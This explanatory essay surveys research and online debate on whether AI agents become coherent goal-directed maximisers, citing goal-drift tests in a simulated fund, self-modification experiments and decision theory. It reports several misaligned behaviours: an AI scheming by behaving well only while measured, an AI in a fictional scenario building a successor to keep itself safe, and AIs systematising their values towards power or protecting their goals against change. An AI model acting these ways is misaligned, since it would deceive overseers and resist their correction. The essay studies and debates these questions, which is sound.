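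The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the researchers overemphasised the increases. He points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. After criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the research to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

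### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an optimiser. It starts at a random point on a bowl-shaped surface and repeatedly takes a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The height of the surface is

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

where *b* is the lowest point and *A* makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. Each training example consists of a position and the step the optimiser took from it. After training, the network had to find its own way down by predicting a step, moving to the new position and predicting again. One mistake could therefore put it in a position from which it made others.

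Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but their squared bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same is true of much larger systems, their remaining failures would look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM replies that the smaller networks had a large bias because they lacked the skill to follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. The experiment also used a single objective, so it can't show what happens when training fails to distinguish between two goals. Training did fail in this way in the coin game, and the agent's mistakes there were consistent because it kept running to the right.

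### Whether inconsistent errors mean there is no goal

Error-incoherence doesn't show whether a system has a goal. An archer who aims at the bullseye every time can still score high, because if her arrows scatter evenly around it, her errors are all variance. Someone who chose a new spot at random before each shot could leave the same pattern of arrows. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0, as RobertM says, so a low score isn't evidence of a goal either.

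One of the paper's researchers agreed in the comments that the original term, "incoherence", had caused a lot of confusion. The researchers had measured only whether a model's errors were consistent across repeated attempts. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

The measure also counts deliberate variety as inconsistency. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but the results will vary from game to game.

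Another commenter defended the research, arguing that a very capable system with a settled wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, so it should fail in the same way each time. Varied failures would then be some evidence that the system has no such goal, though the commenter called the paper's evidence about future systems "extremely weak". RobertM replied that a scheming system would behave well while anyone was measuring it. Its few errors might then be unintended, and would vary as other systems' errors do.

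Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They treat a language model as a dynamical system, whose state changes from step to step according to a rule, and note that almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. RobertM quotes Claude's reply that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training makes language models do so. One of the researchers accepted this and said that developers have to work hard to get almost every interesting property. The rarity of such systems therefore does not determine how much consistency training provides.

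Commenters also found it odd to suggest that agents are becoming less coherent while AI companies compete to build ones that can finish longer tasks. The researcher replied that companies work to reduce total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance. Both trends could continue together. The later model in the table would finish more tasks than the earlier one, but its remaining failures would be harder to predict.

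### Scoring a policy against a possible goal

A better measure would separate the archer's aim from her shaky hand. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that gave the mouse a score of 0.19, tries to do this by comparing an agent's behaviour with what a possible goal predicts at every level of skill. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. When there is only one decision to make, these policies have the form

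π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′, *s*))

where *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of decision *d* in situation *s*, and the sum covers all the available decisions *d*′. The number β represents skill. At zero, the policy chooses at random. As β increases, the policy chooses the best option more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst.

The goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to *U* is then

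max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of options and the average is over what π actually does. Subtracting log(1/*n*) compares the prediction with random guessing.

Suppose the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. A β of about 0.69 predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If the mouse moves at random, this prediction has an average log-probability of −0.92, which is worse than the −0.69 from guessing. The best β for a random mouse is zero, which gives the same prediction as guessing, so the mouse scores zero.

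The measure also has to address the objection that every behaviour maximises something. If *U* could depend on the agent's actions, any deterministic policy could get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers define *U* over outcomes that exclude the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They prove that an agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so Shah's twitching robot would score zero for any goal about the weather, however regularly it twitched.

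The choice of outcomes therefore matters, because an agent may get a misleadingly low score if researchers leave out the thing it is pursuing. When they don't know the goal, they can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid, enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the full goal fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The search still produced a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

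MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in this kind of grid. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very informative, since the text is the model's own action. Researchers would need to choose outcomes outside the text and be able to run other policies in the same environment. If the model gets its goal from a prompt, the utility function also has to depend on the prompt. A high score applies only to the situations in which researchers observed the agent, which is a serious limit in cases like the coin game.

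### Keeping an assigned goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund to study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal. The system prompt told a language model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news reports and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ever instructing it to change.

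The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If the share of the budget invested in suitable companies fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt told the models to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. All four models drifted to some extent, but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test.

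*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps. The researchers used a more explicit prompt than before, but the older GPT-4o mini still drifted when given it, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. With GPT-4o mini's 30 steps in their context, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it consistently.

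In another test, GPT-4o mini had to follow a temporary goal for 32 steps and then act for ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. Their instructions were to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, so unclear wording doesn't easily explain the failure. Wording mattered in the takeovers without a temporary goal, where GPT-5 mini returned fully to its assigned goal only when the prompt mentioned existing holdings.

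A model can also pursue a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

No fixed utility function over profits and emissions fits the models that switched goals, since the same network pursued either goal depending on its prompt. A function that rewards following the system prompt predicts GPT-5.1's behaviour well throughout these tests. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. The same function fails for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which switched goals when the system prompt changed but usually obeyed the user when the user contradicted it.

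## Whether capable agents would turn themselves into expected utility maximisers

Even if gradient descent produces agents with messy, context-dependent motives, the agents may not keep those motives. An agent that understood itself well enough could notice where its choices conflict and rewrite itself to remove the conflict, or build a successor without it. So some people who accept much of the shard theorists' account of training still expect the process to end in expected utility maximisers.

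### Reflective stability

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. Circular preferences are probably not stable in this sense, because the pizza agent has a reason to change its preferences once it notices that it is paying to end up where it started.

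A commenter on DragonGod's 2022 post separated two questions: what the first generally capable system will look like, and what a highly capable system that can read and rewrite itself will look like. The commenter thought the second was in some ways easier. They knew of no design that was less obviously unstable than an expected utility maximiser, but they didn't claim that expected utility maximisers are reflectively stable.

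A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* predicted that a superintelligent agent made of shards would see a mess of context-dependent influences and refine them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. DragonGod replied that this assumed the conclusion, and asked why evolution hadn't produced simple maximisers if they were better. The commenter had already suggested that evolution hadn't done so because animals can't rewrite themselves. The commenter also thought full coherence would take too much computation, and predicted only that the agent would become more coherent than gradient descent had left it.

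The pressure comes from trades like the cleaning robot's. In the kitchen it leaves two tools unhung to clear one piece of rubbish, and in the workshop it leaves three pieces of rubbish uncleared to hang one tool. The table gives the value of both trades under the robot's weights for each room.

| Trade | Value by kitchen weights | Value by workshop weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen trade | +0.2 | −1.7 |
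| Workshop trade | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Both trades | −2.4 | −1.6 |

If the robot learned to edit itself while it was in the kitchen, it would have a reason to use the kitchen weights everywhere, because this would prevent a loss of 2.6 in the workshop. If it learned in the workshop, it would have a reason to use the workshop weights everywhere. Either way it would end up with a single utility function over rubbish and tools, but which one would depend on the room it was in when it learned to edit itself.

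### From many values to one

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes a more gradual change, in which an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions comes to care mainly about total welfare, decides that honesty matters only as a means to it, and begins to lie whenever lying is useful.

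Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving the values and goals the agent already has. Gradient descent could favour both, since it tends to find simple solutions but changes a network only slowly. The agent might also reason about how to balance its goals in a new situation, and training might then build its conclusions into the weights. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world, while one that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents.

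Ngo doubts that this process would end with an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape, because that goal would be alien and undesirable to the AI's earlier versions. A capable AI would also think in concepts at many scales, so "power" might be about as simple a goal for it as any arrangement of molecules. Values can also become narrower. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if it has further training in which money is the only resource. Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative, and notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food.

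An agent with a single broad value could still make the Allais choices. But systematised values would make the agent's behaviour easier to predict from a simple goal, so Ngo's argument mostly supports convergence in the predictive sense.

One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. W might be a useful shortcut, but the agent could keep checking that it still served X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loved only Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy, but only for their sake. Ngo answered that unsystematised values are often too vague to act on, because they don't settle what counts as lying or what to do when two rules conflict. He also said that a capable mind will probably try to correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

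Another commenter suggested that the agent could settle each conflict by adding an exception to one of its rules, much as chess experts' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions with experience. The agent's values would then become both more definite and more complicated.

### Settling conflicts one at a time

The commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* who expected agents to resolve only the conflicts they notice argued that becoming a utility maximiser in every situation would require an agent to modify itself against its existing preferences. DragonGod agreed, said they would not take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of a simple utility function, and asked another participant whether they would take it.

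The pill may be unattractive largely because of the word "simple". A pill that left someone caring only about friendship would destroy most of what they value. But the argument for self-modification needs only a pill that keeps all their considered trade-offs and only stops them wasting money, which would be much less alarming.

The cleaning robot can stop its waste without any pill by making a rule against both trades and leaving the rest of itself unchanged. The rule saves 2.4 by the kitchen weights and 1.6 by the workshop weights. But it is a compromise, and imposing the kitchen weights everywhere would save slightly more by those weights. A robot that could rewrite itself before it reached the workshop might do that instead.

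An agent with many values would face many conflicts of this kind. Resolving each one could bring the agent closer to trading its values off at consistent rates, much as commitments can fill gaps in its preferences. But the agent has no reason to resolve a conflict that never leaves it worse off, so it might stop long before its choices fit a single utility function.

### Building a coherent successor

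An agent that would never rewrite itself could still build a maximiser. A commenter on the same thread made this point against DragonGod, adding that humans are now building AI systems with new designs. Another commenter thought it explained why humans aren't coherent maximisers themselves, since the shortest path to such an agent for a messy species that can build computers is to create one.

DragonGod replied that people can program a maximiser for a simplified virtual world, but nobody knows how to design a capable one. The first commenter answered that people, or the AIs they build, may learn how, and that they could always put a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans. The mind would propose plans and predict their results, a fixed function would score the results, and the system would carry out the plan with the best expected score. The commenter called this inefficient and,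 for most goals, a very bad idea, but saw no reason it would be impossible.

Such a system would be a maximiser in the mechanistic sense. Its behaviour might still not fit its utility function well, because the mind inside could fail to propose some plans or mispredict the results of others. Someone would also have to supply the function. A messy agent has no single utility function, and any it wrote down might leave out things it cares about.

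In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, an AI with a large collection of conflicting heuristics can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It therefore builds its successor around the goal of making the world safe for the original AI, and leaves the details for later. The scenario shows why an agent with complicated values might build something with a simpler goal, but it isn't evidence that this would happen.

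The human example is weaker than it looks, because people are building their most capable AI systems by gradient descent, and whether gradient descent produces expected utility maximisers is the question in dispute.

### Updateless agents and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, questioned whether reflection leads to expected utility. In a comment on DragonGod's 2022 post, he argued that reflectively stable agents are updateless. An updateless agent chooses a policy for everything it might observe, and keeps caring about possibilities that its observations rule out. Garrabrant said that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about those possibilities.

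The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $50 and brings nothing in return, so an agent that considers only the actual situation refuses.

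Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$50) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,975

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that would refuse after tails therefore has a reason, before the toss, to turn itself into one that would pay. Its way of responding to observations isn't reflectively stable.

One participant argued that paying violates independence. Let P be paying $50, N be not paying, and M be whatever the agent receives after heads. By itself, N is better than P, so independence requires the agent to prefer an even chance of N or M to an even chance of P or M. An agent that pays prefers the reverse. The participant also saw a problem with this argument, because M depends on the agent's policy. It is $1 million for an agent that pays and nothing for one that refuses. The full choice is therefore between an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $1 million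 and getting nothing for certain. An ordinary expected utility maximiser choosing between policies could also take that gamble, so the example doesn't refute the axiom, though it does show that judging each branch separately can go wrong.

Yudkowsky's switch shows more clearly how a violation of independence could survive reflection. The Allais chooser paid a penny to move the switch to B before the coin toss and another to move it back afterwards. An updateless chooser with the same preferences settles on a policy at the start, so it moves the switch to B and leaves it there. Without the coin toss, it would still take the certain million. Its preferences violate independence, but it never pays the second penny and its policy isn't dominated.

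Others pointed out that theorists usually state updateless decision theories in terms of expected utility. Garrabrant agreed, but thought the theorists had kept the formula without reconsidering the reasons for it. An updateless agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and choose the policy that leads to its favourite lottery. He claimed only that rational agents don't need to have utility functions.

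Another participant thought it crazy to base a choice on possible worlds that the choice can't affect. A variant of the mugging makes refusal harder to defend. The predictor asks for $50 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $1 million if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $999,950 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The variant still relies on an extremely good predictor.

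Another reply was that "coherence" means little for an agent that makes a single choice of policy, because the agent makes no other decision that this one could be consistent with. An observer who saw only that choice could often find a utility function to fit it. Any incoherence would show only in what the agent would have chosen from a different set of policies. The person who argued this didn't think it settled the matter in favour of updatelessness, which they thought still lacked a proper account of coherence.

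Garrabrant doubted that learned systems would be updateless by the time people lost control of them, but he thought that systems able to understand and easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless. The same ability would let an agent turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, so anyone who predicts that change has to explain why the agent wouldn't become updateless too.

### Coherent weights or coherent processes

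In an online discussion in 2026, one writer doubted that making AI systems more capable would make them more coherent. People become more capable by earning money, studying, or making powerful friends, but they try to become more coherent in other ways, such as taking a long walk to reflect on what they really want. The writer thought coherence was more likely to appear in a running process than in a model's weights.

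One reason, given by a commenter, is that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from minds. A process that completes a long and varied task has to keep all its actions aimed at that task. The longer and more varied the task, the more the process resembles an agent with the task as its goal.

This fits the newer models that kept to whichever investment goal their prompt assigned. A single utility function may predict such a process well while it lasts, but finishing the task doesn't require that function to carry over to the next one.

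The commenter also argued that capable minds would make themselves coherent. Shards with long-term goals can plan, so they would bring the short-sighted ones under control and negotiate with one another. The writer replied that data and the environment generally shape a mind more than its current motives do, and that training might keep rewarding short-term shards. The writer added that if language models wanted to complete as many tasks as possible, they would try to get more of them, and they don't. Another participant disagreed, arguing that the results of experiments on o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet make sense only if the models care about something beyond the current episode.

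### Language models that examine their own goals

A running process could change later ones if it had a memory. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd (2025) imagines a language-model agent that sorts product reviews for a user. After each step, it asks what the step was for, and this leads it back to the user's request. It may then ask why it follows users' requests. It might conclude that following instructions is simply what it does, or that it should combine the values it has in different contexts into one overarching goal.

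Herd thinks such reasoning could cause a sudden change. An agent that wants both to make paperclips and to collect stamps can't pursue both with full effort. Once it realises that it might later drop one of them, it has a reason to decide which matters more and to protect that decision. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may not prevent this, because it teaches a model to stick to whatever goal is in the prompt rather than to a particular goal.

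A commenter questioned how much reflection can change. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty, and training may have made following instructions just as basic to language models. Herd replied that hunger strikers suffer, and sometimes die, for a goal they reached by reasoning.

Lucassen and colleagues argue that skill at long tasks could itself lead a model to examine its goals. An agent that plans well should reconsider any part of its plan, however high-level, if doing so would change what it does next. In a simple test, they told models to start solving quadratic equations with a method that might fail, then interrupted them to ask whether they should switch. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5 did not.

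They also tested whether models would remove inconsistencies in their preferences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between pairs of cards from the card game Dominion. The researchers found the cycles in each model's choices, described them to the model, and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 and, unlike GPT-3.5, always chose to remove them, across six versions of the question.

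Both models are now old, and neither changed itself. The cards are also only a means of winning, so a cycle among them is a mistake about the game. A model that agrees to correct such a mistake might not give up one of two things it values for their own sake.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six newer models make real changes, though only to their system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, then repeatedly drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned goal, and in the others it had to make itself happier or better. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only one of its nine runs, and in a run that Stroganov extended, it was still making changes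 after 101 versions.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, but there was little sign of values merging into a single value. One finished prompt by Claude Opus 4.5 listed honesty, respect for people's autonomy and curiosity among its principles, with no rule for trading them off. Three of the models tended to write longer prompts as they went on, and one of GPT-5.1's grew to about 2,800 words. The prompts show what the models wrote about their values, not how they acted. The models also had little reason to resolve conflicts between principles, because those conflicts had no consequences for them.
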